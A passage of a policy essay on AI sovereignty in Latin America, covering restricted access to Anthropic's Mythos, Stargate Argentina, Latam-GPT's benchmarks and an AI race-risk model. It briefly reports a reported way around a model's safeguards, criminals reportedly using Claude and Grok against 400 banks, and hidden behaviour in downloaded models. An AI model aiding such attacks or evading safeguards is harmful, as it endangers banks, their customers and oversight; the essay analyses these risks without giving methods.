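Gupta and Reddie weaken their argument when they note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, a leading model, on chips that export rules allowed. If controls aimed at China failed to stop DeepSeek, looser controls on Peru are unlikely to explain why it has no frontier laboratory. Gupta and Reddie could answer that Peruvian developers have less money and experience to work around the rules. That is probably true, but it would make the shortage of money and experience a bigger obstacle than the rules.

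Closed weights could do the most harm to a project like Latam-GPT. On these assumptions, the regional team's own training costs about $600,000 in chip rental, and repeating Meta's training would add almost $9 million. If all the companies that publish good models stopped for safety reasons, regional developers would have to find that money or start from a weaker model. Chinese open-weight models make this unlikely for now.

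### Who gets Mythos

Most of Latin America will use frontier models rather than train them, so access to finished models may matter more than any training rule. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. Kutler and Weldon (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos* that the company said AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Starling Insights, the British government told Anthropic that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

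Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, including Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, under a programme called Project Glasswing. They could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

Europeans complained early. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported in April that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access, partly to keep competition fair. In May, Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) said the episode exposed "the real sovereignty problem in European payments". By June, Glasswing had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* describes Glasswing as a collaboration with the US government.

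Washington then imposed the export-control directive of 12 June, which led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic opposed the directive, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic found that it exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

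Some American users regained access before foreign customers did. On 26 June the US government let a small group of American cyberdefenders and infrastructure operators use Mythos 5 again, according to CR Hoy's *EE. UU. autoriza acceso limitado a modelo de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls altogether. In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the US government about any malicious activity it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Foreign customers seem to have had no say in these terms.

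Lifting the controls did not get Latin American governments into the programme. In September, authorities from seven countries, including Brazil, told Folha that they were having difficulty getting access to Mythos. They had the same trouble with Daybreak, OpenAI's rival programme. Only American and European authorities had access to either. Two Brazilian officials, speaking anonymously, said Anthropic's representatives had told them that admission depended on approval from the company's senior leaders. Brazil's consulate in San Francisco also raised the matter, without success.

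Close ties with the United States did not help much. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on chips, AI and critical minerals whose members were supposed to get priority access to American technology. Ministers and agency heads at a meeting in Cancún said those four countries had no access either. Mexico and Colombia were also excluded. Anthropic and OpenAI did not answer Folha's questions.

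Anthropic's ordinary commercial models are already in use in Latin America. ueno bank (2026), in Paraguay, announced in September that it was using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI, with software from Salesforce. Since the spring, Anthropic has also opened a more formal route to its restricted models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can get the newest version of Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biology research. A Latin American bank or university can presumably apply, but none appears to have said publicly that it has Mythos.

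### What exclusion costs, and what it prevents

Being left out has a cost even for a country that never wanted the model. Companies with Mythos find more flaws and publish more repairs, and attackers can study a repair to work out what was wrong. Rodolfo Avelino, a computer scientist at Insper in São Paulo, told Folha that this takes days and in many cases only hours. If a bank installs n repairs late, its total exposure is roughly

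n × (days to install − days to work out the flaw).

If attackers reverse-engineer a repair in two days and a bank takes 30 days to install it, the bank is exposed for 28 days. If Mythos doubles the number of repairs, it also doubles the number of these periods of exposure. The repairs do help Latin American banks that install them promptly, because those banks often run the same software as banks in New York. But they don't cover software that only Brazil uses, such as the code behind Pix, which the American partners have little reason to search for flaws. A country that builds its own public systems, as sovereignty critics want, may therefore need its own access to Mythos more than a country that buys everything from Microsoft.

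Safety advocates reply that some capabilities are dangerous whoever has them. In October 2026, for example, the security firm Straiker reported that a group called CyberCartel, possibly linked to Mexico, had used AI to attack more than 400 Latin American banks. Tribuna's *Una red vinculada a México usó Claude y Grok en ciberataques* (2026) names the tools as Claude and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. If criminals can do this with AI products already on sale, a stronger model that anyone could download would probably put the same banks at greater risk.

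The case is a good argument against giving Mythos to everyone, but also for giving it to the 400 banks, or at least to the agencies that protect them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that the result depends on who can contest decisions and hold the operators to account.

By that standard, the danger of the model justifies vetting but not the way Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have chosen their partners. When they announced that they were expanding their programmes, both companies said they had admitted allies of the United States but didn't say which ones. A country's alliance with the United States is weak evidence that its central bank can keep a model secure. Some of the delay may be innocent, since the EU's cybersecurity agency took more than two months to meet Anthropic's security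 standards. But the two Brazilian officials heard that a place depended on Anthropic's senior leaders, and a government can't prepare for an executive's decision the way it can prepare to meet a security standard.

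## The view that investment and adoption matter more

Many politicians and investors in Latin America would say the problem with Mythos is simply that the region can't access it. They think the main danger for the region is being left out of AI, and that governments should address this before worrying about dependence or catastrophe.

Their case starts with who gains from a new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, while most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. If AI is similar, a country can gain a lot without owning an AI company. A rough formula for its yearly gain, as a share of GDP, is

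a × s − p

where a is the share of the economy's work in which people use AI, s is the average saving on that work, and p is what the country pays foreign suppliers. Suppose people use AI in 5% of the work, save 20% there and pay 0.2% of GDP for it. The country gains 0.8% of GDP. With a local model that saves only 15%, it would gain 0.75%, even if every cent of the price stayed at home. Doubling the use of the foreign model, and the bill with it, would raise the gain to 1.6%. The numbers are invented, but few of the region's small companies have adopted AI, so there is plenty of room for wider use.

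Nordhaus's estimate may be too optimistic a guide, because it is based on an economy where rivals could usually copy a good idea. The "intellectual monopolies" that Cecilia Rikap describes could keep much more than 2% of the value of their innovations.

The next argument is that Latin America can't afford to build frontier models. Tom Reed interviewed Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026). Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years, and some three million of Nvidia's advanced chips, to build a competitive frontier model. Brazil's national AI plan totals roughly $4 billion, less than 1% of that amount. Leicht's ideal coalition includes no Latin American country, and he doubts that even the rich countries in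 it would pay.

Foreign companies might pay for data centres themselves and train local people to run them. Ministers may also see no point in prioritising the risk of an AI catastrophe when they can do so little about it. Their limited influence is a good reason not to plan on preventing a catastrophe alone, but it doesn't justify failing to prepare for one.

### Argentina's offer

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has pursued foreign AI investment more openly than most leaders in the region. In May 2024 he went to Silicon Valley to court the heads of Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On 10 October 2025, two weeks before midterm elections, his office announced Stargate Argentina, a data centre in Patagonia that would use up to 500 megawatts of power and cost up to $25 billion.

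OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy, an Argentine company. Sam Altman called Sur Energy one of the country's main energy companies, although its LinkedIn page had only three posts, all about Stargate. OpenAI did not plan to invest any money, according to Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025). Sur Energy would raise the money from investment funds, and OpenAI would buy the computing power. A draft resolution in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2025) asked the government to say whether any agreement existed.

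By September 2026 the project had made little progress. Sur Energy's co-founder, Emiliano Kargieman, had hoped to start building in 2026 and open in early 2027. *Chau GPT?* (2026), in the Buenos Aires Times, reported in May that nobody had presented the project to the government. In August Kargieman said that he was working with the province of Neuquén to find a site and that OpenAI still had to sign the final contract, as Miller reported for Reuters on 7 September.

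Perfil's *Argentinos* (2026), an opinion piece that calls Argentines the caretakers of other people's AI, asks how much of the $25 billion would stay in the country. Two rival developers expect to spend $10 million to $12 million per megawatt on the first stages of their Patagonian data centres, while Stargate's figure works out at $50 million. The difference is presumably the cost of chips, in which case nearly four-fifths of the $25 billion would go to foreign manufacturers.

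Kargieman expects about 100 permanent jobs, mostly in maintenance, and says employment is not the reason to build. Much of the lasting local income would come from electricity sales. A site that drew 500 megawatts all year would use about 4.4 million megawatt-hours, worth about $220 million at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The money would be welcome in Neuquén, but Argentina would be earning it by selling energy, much as it already does with gas.

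To attract such projects, the government's investment regime, RIGI, offers qualifying projects a low corporate income tax rate of 25% and guarantees their tax, customs and currency rules for 30 years. A proposed successor, the "Super RIGI", would cut the rate to 15% for projects above $1 billion and names data centres, according to The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports*. The lower house passed it by 130 votes to 106 in June 2026, according to Punto Biz's *El Gobierno da otro paso con el Súper Rigi* (2026).

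The Senate was harder to persuade. Perfil's *Súper RIGI* (2026) reports that the government accepted changes on local suppliers and on power generation for large data centres. Allied senators then asked for more changes to help national industry, and the bill stalled again on 2 September (Sieira, *El Súper RIGI vuelve a trabarse en el Senado*, 2026). In iProfesional's *Regimen para data centers en Argentina genero polémica y preocupa a ambientalistas* (2026), Argentina is accused of opening its doors to AI "without conditions or limits". That charge therefore fits Milei's original bill better than any version the Senate seemed willing to pass.

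Taxes may not be the main obstacle. Amazon is going ahead with a very large data centre in Chile and Google is building one in Uruguay, while Argentina has only small ones, around Buenos Aires. Miller reports that Patagonia still lacks much of the infrastructure and connectivity that large data centres need, and that some investors may wait for the 2027 presidential election. Investors have much less reason to rely on a 30-year guarantee if the next president might break it.

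Argentina also did not endorse the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It is missing from the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), which has 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. A refusal would fit Milei's politics. In November 2024, the leaders of Argentina's parliament were the only ones in the G20 who did not sign a statement calling for ethical and transparent regulation of AI, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina refuses to sign G20 statement on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

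Argentina is missing from the New Delhi list, but so are Uruguay, Ecuador and Venezuela, and the United States is on it. IANS's *Argentina congratulates India on AI summit, sees scope for cooperation* (2026) quotes Argentina's ambassador praising the event two days before the declaration. The declaration favours wide adoption and relies on voluntary measures, so Milei would have had little to object to. His government does not seem to have explained its absence, and the absence supports no firm conclusion.

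### Brazil wants both

Lula is much harsher about technology companies than Milei is, but he too wants their data centres. After his New Delhi speech against domination by a few companies, he met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Tech Policy Press, Lula described his plan to attract data-centre investment, and the meeting ended with a promise to "deepen the partnership".

Lula had already combined regulation with tax breaks. On 17 September 2025, he signed the child-protection statute, proposed special duties for the largest platforms and signed a provisional measure suspending several federal taxes on data-centre equipment. Unlike Milei, he attached conditions specific to data centres. Companies had to use clean energy, reserve at least 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market and invest in Brazilian research. The measure lapsed in February 2026, before Congress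 had made it permanent.

But local capacity doesn't bring local control, as James Görgen, a Brazilian public-policy specialist, points out in CircleID.

Brazil is also a large customer. Tech Policy Press, citing a 2025 study, reports that the country spent more than $200 million on Google products over three and a half years. The figure appears to come from *Contratos, Códigos e Controle* (Silva, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), which draws on public procurement records. The national procurement portal shows 939 million reais of contracts for Google services between 2022 and June 2025, or about $170 million at the mid-2025 exchange rate. Another federal database has a further 133 million reais since 2014, which brings the total close to $200 million, though some contracts may appear in both. The published figure is therefore a little high. It also treats the value of contracts as money spent,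 and some of that money stays with Brazilian resellers.

Google's contracts in the portal grew surprisingly fast while Lula was president, from 7 million reais in 2023 to 114 million in 2024 and 817 million in the first half of 2025. Some of the rise may only reflect more agencies using the portal, which was new in 2021.

Silva and colleagues estimate that Brazil's public sector has spent at least 23 billion reais on foreign software, cloud and security services since 2014. They compare this to paying rent forever and calculate that the money could have built 86 data centres. The data centre comparison is weak because data centres don't replace word processors or databases, which Brazil would still have had to pay people to write.

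The purchases seem likely to continue. In December 2025 the Brazilian government published the Ministry of Management and Innovation's *Catálogo de Produtos e Serviços Google*, which lists what public bodies can buy under a national agreement. Public bodies don't have to buy anything, and they must study alternatives first. Even Serpro, one of the state companies Lula wants to use to link the government's records, has contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei. Congresso em Foco's *Soberania nacional e a política de data centers no Brasil* reports that the sharpest criticism of this policy comes from universities.

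Lula could reasonably answer that a government can buy from Google and still regulate it. He would need to get something in return for the purchases and tax breaks while the company still wants the deal.

### Adapting other countries' AI

Leicht and Ball (2026) turn the case for adoption into a strategy in *The Race Worth Winning*. Ball advised the White House on AI in 2025, and two American think tanks, the Carnegie Endowment and the Foundation for American Innovation, published the paper. The advice therefore comes from the country whose companies would make most of the sales, though it could still be right.

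Leicht and Ball write for middle powers, by which they mean only countries with substantial industry and institutions. They argue that these countries were never going to win the race to build AI, but could lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. They warn against closing borders to the technology and against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives". Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Chile plausibly qualify as middle powers, while Honduras and Bolivia would find the advice harder to follow.

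The paper does not settle how a country can secure lasting access to imported AI. In his interview with Reed, Leicht suggests a trade like the one Forethought recommends, in which countries host data centres for American companies and in return demand access to every model sold in the United States. He would have countries sign with the companies rather than the US government, because a company with billions invested abroad has a reason to lobby its own government for permission to keep serving the host countries.

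Stargate Argentina would be a natural place to try this, but neither OpenAI nor Sur Energy has publicly promised Argentina access. Eleven months after the project's launch, Argentina was among the countries without access to Daybreak, OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity programme, though it had no finished data centre to bargain with.

Leicht and Ball also want each country to find a bottleneck, something the AI economy needs and can't easily get elsewhere. Patagonia's wind and gas are useful but replaceable, since OpenAI's Stargate programme also has projects in Norway, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Their plan depends on public institutions that can change how they work, but most of the region's governments have not even given their AI strategies a budget.

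People whose income falls when AI does more of the work also need support. Leicht would pay for it through corporate income tax, partly because companies that depend on data centres can't move entirely to tax havens. Milei's bill would cut that tax to 15% for the largest projects and protect their benefits for 30 years. Argentina could get the investment but not much of the revenue that Leicht expects to help pay for the transition.

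### Who can walk away?

Sovereignty critics would object that a country loses its bargaining power once it has built AI into its hospitals and tax office. Leicht largely shares this fear. Speaking to Reed on 19 June 2026, a week after the American directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, he was much gloomier than the February paper. He thought most countries without frontier models would by default take on the risks of AI and get few of the benefits, and that they might eventually be unable to refuse American demands for land or military bases.

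Advocates of adoption can reply that a country also keeps little leverage over foreign AI companies by avoiding their products. A company with no customers in Peru loses nothing by ignoring Peru, and if avoiding AI leaves the country poorer, it will have less bargaining power in other negotiations too.

Data centres also shift bargaining power towards the host country, unlike software. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign companies lose power over a host country once they have invested there, because they can't move a mine or an oil well, which he called the obsolescing bargain. A finished data centre in Neuquén would give Argentina some of the same power, while a hospital that came to rely on OpenAI's models would give power to OpenAI.

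Argentina may not be able to use its leverage in this bargain. The 30-year guarantees exist to stop a future government from changing the terms after the money is spent, so Argentina is in effect giving up later leverage to get the investment now. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, and a company that dislikes its host country can install the next generation in another one.

A company with a large local business also will not necessarily use its influence to benefit the host country. Leicht counts on companies to lobby Washington, but they also lobby in Brasília. Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) describes 75 government-relations professionals who work for 15 technology companies and whose lobbying in Congress has repeatedly blocked rules the companies opposed. The lobbying does not always succeed, since Congress passed the child-protection statute.

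A buyer can limit how much a supplier overcharges by making it cheaper to leave. The ministry that would pay a surcharge of $3 million a year rather than spend $12 million on moving might cut the cost of moving to $4 million by keeping its data in open formats and regularly testing a second model. The supplier could then overcharge it by only $1 million a year, so these preparations are worth up to $2 million a year to the ministry. They are easiest to arrange before signing, while several companies still want the contract. Even then, a Latin American government has little bargaining power over a model like Mythos, which has few substitutes.

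## Would more AI developers spread power or speed up the race?

A government with five AI suppliers to choose from is harder to pressure than one with two, so sovereignty critics usually welcome new developers and models that anyone can download. Many safety advocates would prefer fewer of both, because they fear that each new developer gives the others another reason to hurry and that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

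### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the first of these fears into a short mathematical model. Several developers compete to build the first transformative AI. Chance gives each one a capability c, anywhere between 0 and µ with equal likelihood. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so a developer's score is

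c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much each developer dislikes a rival's win. The developer doesn't care who wins when e = 0 and thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

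In one version of the model, everybody knows everybody's capability. The most capable developer then always wins, and chooses

s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1, where "lead" is the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6. The leader can spend its whole lead of 0.3 on safety before even a completely reckless runner-up catches it. The risk of disaster is therefore 70%. If the runner-up minds losing less, it is less willing to gamble on an unsafe AI, and the leader can afford to be more careful.

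When capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average lead among n developers is 1/(n + 1). At full enmity, the average risk is

1 − 1/(n + 1)

or 2/3 with two developers and 5/6 with five. Extra developers add to the danger because somebody is more likely to be close behind the leader. The last column of the table applies the paper's formula to a lower level of enmity.

| Developers | Average lead | Average risk, enmity 1 | Average risk, enmity 0.5 |
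|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 1/6 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 1/11 | 91% | 82% |

Halving the enmity among five developers reduces the risk about as much as cutting their number to two. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers merge, but also that they reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. A sovereignty critic should much prefer reducing enmity, since it doesn't concentrate the industry further.

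These percentages depend on the assumption that cutting corners can make up for any lack of ability, and they are not forecasts. If ability counts for five times as much (µ = 5), the risk at full enmity falls to 19% with two developers and 39% with five.

The rule that more developers mean more danger also has an exception. Extra developers can make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak developers then cut corners, and they are unlikely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, the paper's formula gives a risk of 3% with two developers and about 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues see little practical use for this, because if a team were split to add a developer, each half would still remember the other's capability.

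In the same model, the risk is lowest when developers know nobody's capability, including their own. In the original example, that risk is 1/2 with two developers and 4/5 with five. Public rankings of AI models might therefore do some harm by showing companies how close their rivals are. The result concerns knowledge of capability, so it isn't an argument against publishing safety tests.

### Is Latam-GPT a racer?

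When capabilities are public in this model, the leader responds only to the runner-up, so a new developer adds risk only if it is more capable than the runner-up. If a third developer with a capability of 0.05 joins the race between developers at 0.9 and 0.6, the lead is still 0.3 and the risk is still 70%. If the newcomer's capability is 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

Latam-GPT is far behind the most advanced AI models. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* describes it as an attempt to reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology. CENIA released the 70-billion-parameter model's weights at the start of June 2026, but built it from Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024. According to Featherless' *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026), CENIA continued the training on about 297 billion tokens of text covering 20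 Latin American countries, then trained the model to follow instructions.

In the slides *Latam GPT*, Florez (2026), the team leader for this training, estimates that it requires 1.26 × 10²³ operations and costs about $360,000. That amount of computation is roughly 2% of what Meta had already used to train the base model, and well below the thresholds for the strictest rules in Europe and California. Florez's estimate of six days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips looks optimistic, since the chips would take about four weeks at 40% of their peak speed. By the same estimates, training a model of the same size from scratch on two trillion tokens would cost about $1.2 million, and that model would be trained on far less text than Llama was.

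Latam-GPT's initial budget was about $550,000. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* reports that about $300,000 came from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF, the region's development bank. The team trained the first version on Amazon's cloud, but Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* reports that the team plans to use a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile. In October 2026 Microsoft promised $250,000 in credits for its Azure cloud, as much as CAF contributed.

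CENIA published no test scores with the weights, so a language-model researcher ran independent tests in Spanish, described in vgaraujov's *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (facts about Latin America) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (human-reviewed regional questions) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
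| MMLU-ProX (general knowledge and reasoning) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |

Latam-GPT beats Llama by two or three points on the two regional tests, which CENIA helped create, but trails it by almost 16 points on the general one. Google's Gemma, with less than half as many parameters, scores highest on two of the three tests. Most of the scores come from single runs, and another AI model graded the regional answers, so small differences mean little.

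The likely cause of the loss is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. Florez's slides also show that general knowledge fell during training, from 73% to 63% on the English-language MMLU exam. Another regional model has had similar trouble. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) found that PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general models on questions about Latin American culture.

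Latam-GPT's backers don't describe it as a competitor to the leading AI developers. Bove (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*, interviewed CENIA's chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, about why the project does not seek to compete with other initiatives. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) likewise says the goal isn't to match Silicon Valley. Under the race model, safety advocates therefore have no reason to oppose Latam-GPT.

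It is less clear whether the region gains much from owning this particular model. Tech Policy Press points out that large companies could cheaply adapt their own products to Latin America. The blogger vgaraujov suspects that the texts and tests will outlast the model, because developers can use them to improve any model. Maia Levy Daniel's proposal to offer the texts to frontier companies also assumes that they can improve other models.

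Florez makes a more ambitious argument for ownership. In the slides, Florez predicts that by 2030 AI will do most knowledge work, the owners of the models will capture the gains, and "the rest of the world rents it". If so, a model based on one from 2024 won't protect anybody for long. The argument therefore seems to require a frontier project, which would add another competitor to the race if it succeeded. Anton Leicht estimates that such a project would cost $500 billion, which suggests that Latin America won't build one soon.

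### Who is the winner?

The race model also leaves out a danger that worries both groups, because it counts a safe AI as a success no matter who owns it or how they use it. A company that built its AI safely and then used it to take over a government would count as a complete success. People outside the race can't affect the outcome in the model, and it doesn't measure what they lose when one developer wins.

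A small addition, which is not in the paper, shows how much this could matter. Let k be the chance that a safe winner abuses its power. The chance of a good outcome is then

s × (1 − k).

In the original example, merging five developers into two doubles average safety, from 1/6 to 1/3. The merger is worthwhile unless it more than halves 1 − k, the chance of avoiding abuse. If the chance of abuse was 20% with five developers, it would have to exceed 60% with two for the merger to do more harm than good. Nobody knows either number, but a critic who thinks abuse would be almost certain with two AI companies can accept the rest of the model and still oppose the merger, as can a safety advocate who worries mainly about coups.

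The model also assumes that the race has a single finish line and that each developer's ability is independent of the others'. In practice, developers release new AI models every few months and learn much from one another's work. That makes the developers just behind the leaders much more important to this dispute than Latam-GPT.

### Downloading a near-frontier model

A Latin American government that wants independence from American AI companies can download an open-weight model instead of training its own. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier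 flagship models had been two to six months behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about four months and put the price of the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, but its estimate of the lag is similar to Raschka's. The real gap is probably wider, since companies may have stronger unreleased models. Even so, few tax offices or schools would suffer much from using AI that is three or four months behind.

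Most of the key open-weight models to choose from are Chinese. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists ten key Chinese releases from December 2024 to August 2026 and only one American release, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

The US government says the Chinese companies caught up through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, jointly warned about the practice. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale and to the breaches of the American companies' terms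 of use. They call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

The agencies have an interest in attributing China's progress to distillation, which can't by itself account for a competitive model. Such a model also needs chips, engineers and a great deal of other training. But if the agencies are even partly right, a ministry in Lima that runs Kimi still depends indirectly on American laboratories. If those laboratories learned to block distillation, Chinese models would probably fall further behind. Sovereignty critics may also notice that the agencies call the practice "systematic extraction", and that Mejias and Couldry use similar terms for what technology companies do to everyone else.

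In the race model, a follower that copies the leader keeps the lead small, which makes the leader less careful. Taken literally, though, the model suggests that American leaders should ignore the Chinese companies, because they are not the closest rivals. In a September 2026 ranking that Mozilla reproduces, closed models held the top four places and open models the next four, so the runner-up was also closed.

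Differences in enmity could change this, a possible refinement that Armstrong and colleagues mention but don't work out. Suppose a friendly rival with an enmity of 0.2 is 0.1 behind the leader. The leader could then choose a safety level of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. A bitter rival with an enmity of 1 that is 0.3 behind would limit the leader to 0.3/1 = 0.3. The hostile developer in third place matters more than the friendly one in second, which may be why American companies talk so much about China.

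Open weights could also bring new developers closer to the leaders. A Brazilian laboratory that adapted Kimi would start about three months behind them instead of more than two years. It would still lack the computing power to produce the next frontier model, so safety advocates have more reason to worry about a rich company that adapts Kimi.

### What criminals can download

Many safety advocates object to open weights more because of misuse than because of racing, since people who download a model can remove its safeguards and keep their copy permanently.

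*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, compares models' abilities in hacking and computer security. The top open-weight model on this measure, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If the lag holds, hacking abilities that now exist only in closed models will be free to download in about half a year.

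In theory, that half-year gives defenders a head start, but Latin American authorities have struggled to get into the Mythos and Daybreak programmes. If they remain outside, their banks may have to wait for an open release to get a comparable tool, and criminals would get it the same day.

Keeping weights closed wouldn't stop the attacks either. The CyberCartel group reportedly used Claude and Grok, both commercial products, against Latin American banks. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American releases would have left the leading Chinese models available and made buyers who wanted open weights more dependent on China. The misuse argument is strongest for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a software update can't fix people's vulnerability to one.

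### Does a Chinese model reduce dependence or move it?

That depends on who runs the model. The table compares five arrangements a ministry might choose. Its comparisons are inferences from how the systems work, not findings from any one study.

| Arrangement | Who can cut off service? | Who might get the data? | Who makes the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model on its developer's service | The developer or the US government | The developer; US authorities through a legal order | An American company |
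| Chinese model on its developer's service | The developer or the Chinese government | The developer; Chinese authorities | A Chinese company |
| Chinese weights on an American cloud | The cloud company or the US government | The cloud company; US authorities through a legal order | A Chinese company |
| Chinese weights on the ministry's own servers | Nobody abroad | Only the ministry, if it secures them well | A Chinese company |
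| Latam-GPT on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft or the US government | Microsoft; US authorities through a legal order | CENIA, if it can find a good base model |

Using a Chinese company's service moves the dependence from one foreign country to another. Running a downloaded copy of the company's model on the ministry's own servers is better, because it would keep working through a suspension like Anthropic's in June 2026. Threats from other suppliers would also carry less weight, even if the ministry kept the copy only as a backup.

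But running a copy requires hardware. Latam-GPT needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, roughly the capacity of one H200 chip. Amazon Ergo, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, needs more than a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, or at least eight such chips. Nvidia designs the chips, and the US government controls their export. It can't easily disable chips that a country already has, but it can block the country from buying more.

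The ministry would also have trouble finding out what it had downloaded. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none fully documented its training data. Engineers can test a model for political bias or hidden behaviour, but they can't prove that it has none. Censorship is the usual worry about Chinese models, but American models can offend governments too. South Korean officials objected when OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which their country controls, as disputed with Japan.

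New versions also depend on companies that give away their best work for their own reasons. If Moonshot AI stopped publishing weights, Peru could keep its old model but would have no claim to the next one. Latam-GPT has the same weakness because CENIA built it on a model that Meta chose to release. The name of the released file begins with "Llama-3.1", as Meta's licence requires.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) accepts that countries can't avoid depending on American and Chinese technology, and offers four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. CENIA's Latam-GPT is an attempt at sharing, while a ministry that buys the American model Claude and keeps a copy of the Chinese model Kimi is hedging. Hedging is cheaper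 and gives the ministry better AI, but Latam-GPT trains local people who can judge what foreign companies are selling, which would also make hedging more useful.

### Sovereignty for sale

Technology companies now sell products to meet the demand for independence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) examines Nvidia's blog posts on "sovereign" AI from 2019 to 2025, along with material from cloud companies and model developers. It describes companies offering governments "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that every country needs sovereign AI, which would greatly increase demand for chips.

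The sellers usually define sovereignty as something they can supply, such as local storage or encryption. These features are useful, including for complying with data-protection law. But an American cloud company can still cut off a customer, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 American authorities can demand data it controls, even data it stores abroad. Critics call this kind of marketing "sovereignty washing".

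Yew and colleagues compare such deals to the oil concessions of the twentieth century. The Iraq Petroleum Company had an Iraqi name, but foreign companies owned it. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company used complicated royalty formulas that kept negotiations focused on arithmetic rather than on who should control the oil. Later contracts were more generous on paper, but governments without the expertise to inspect the companies' operations still had little power over them. Similarly, the buyer of a "sovereign cloud" could own the building but be unable to check what happens inside.

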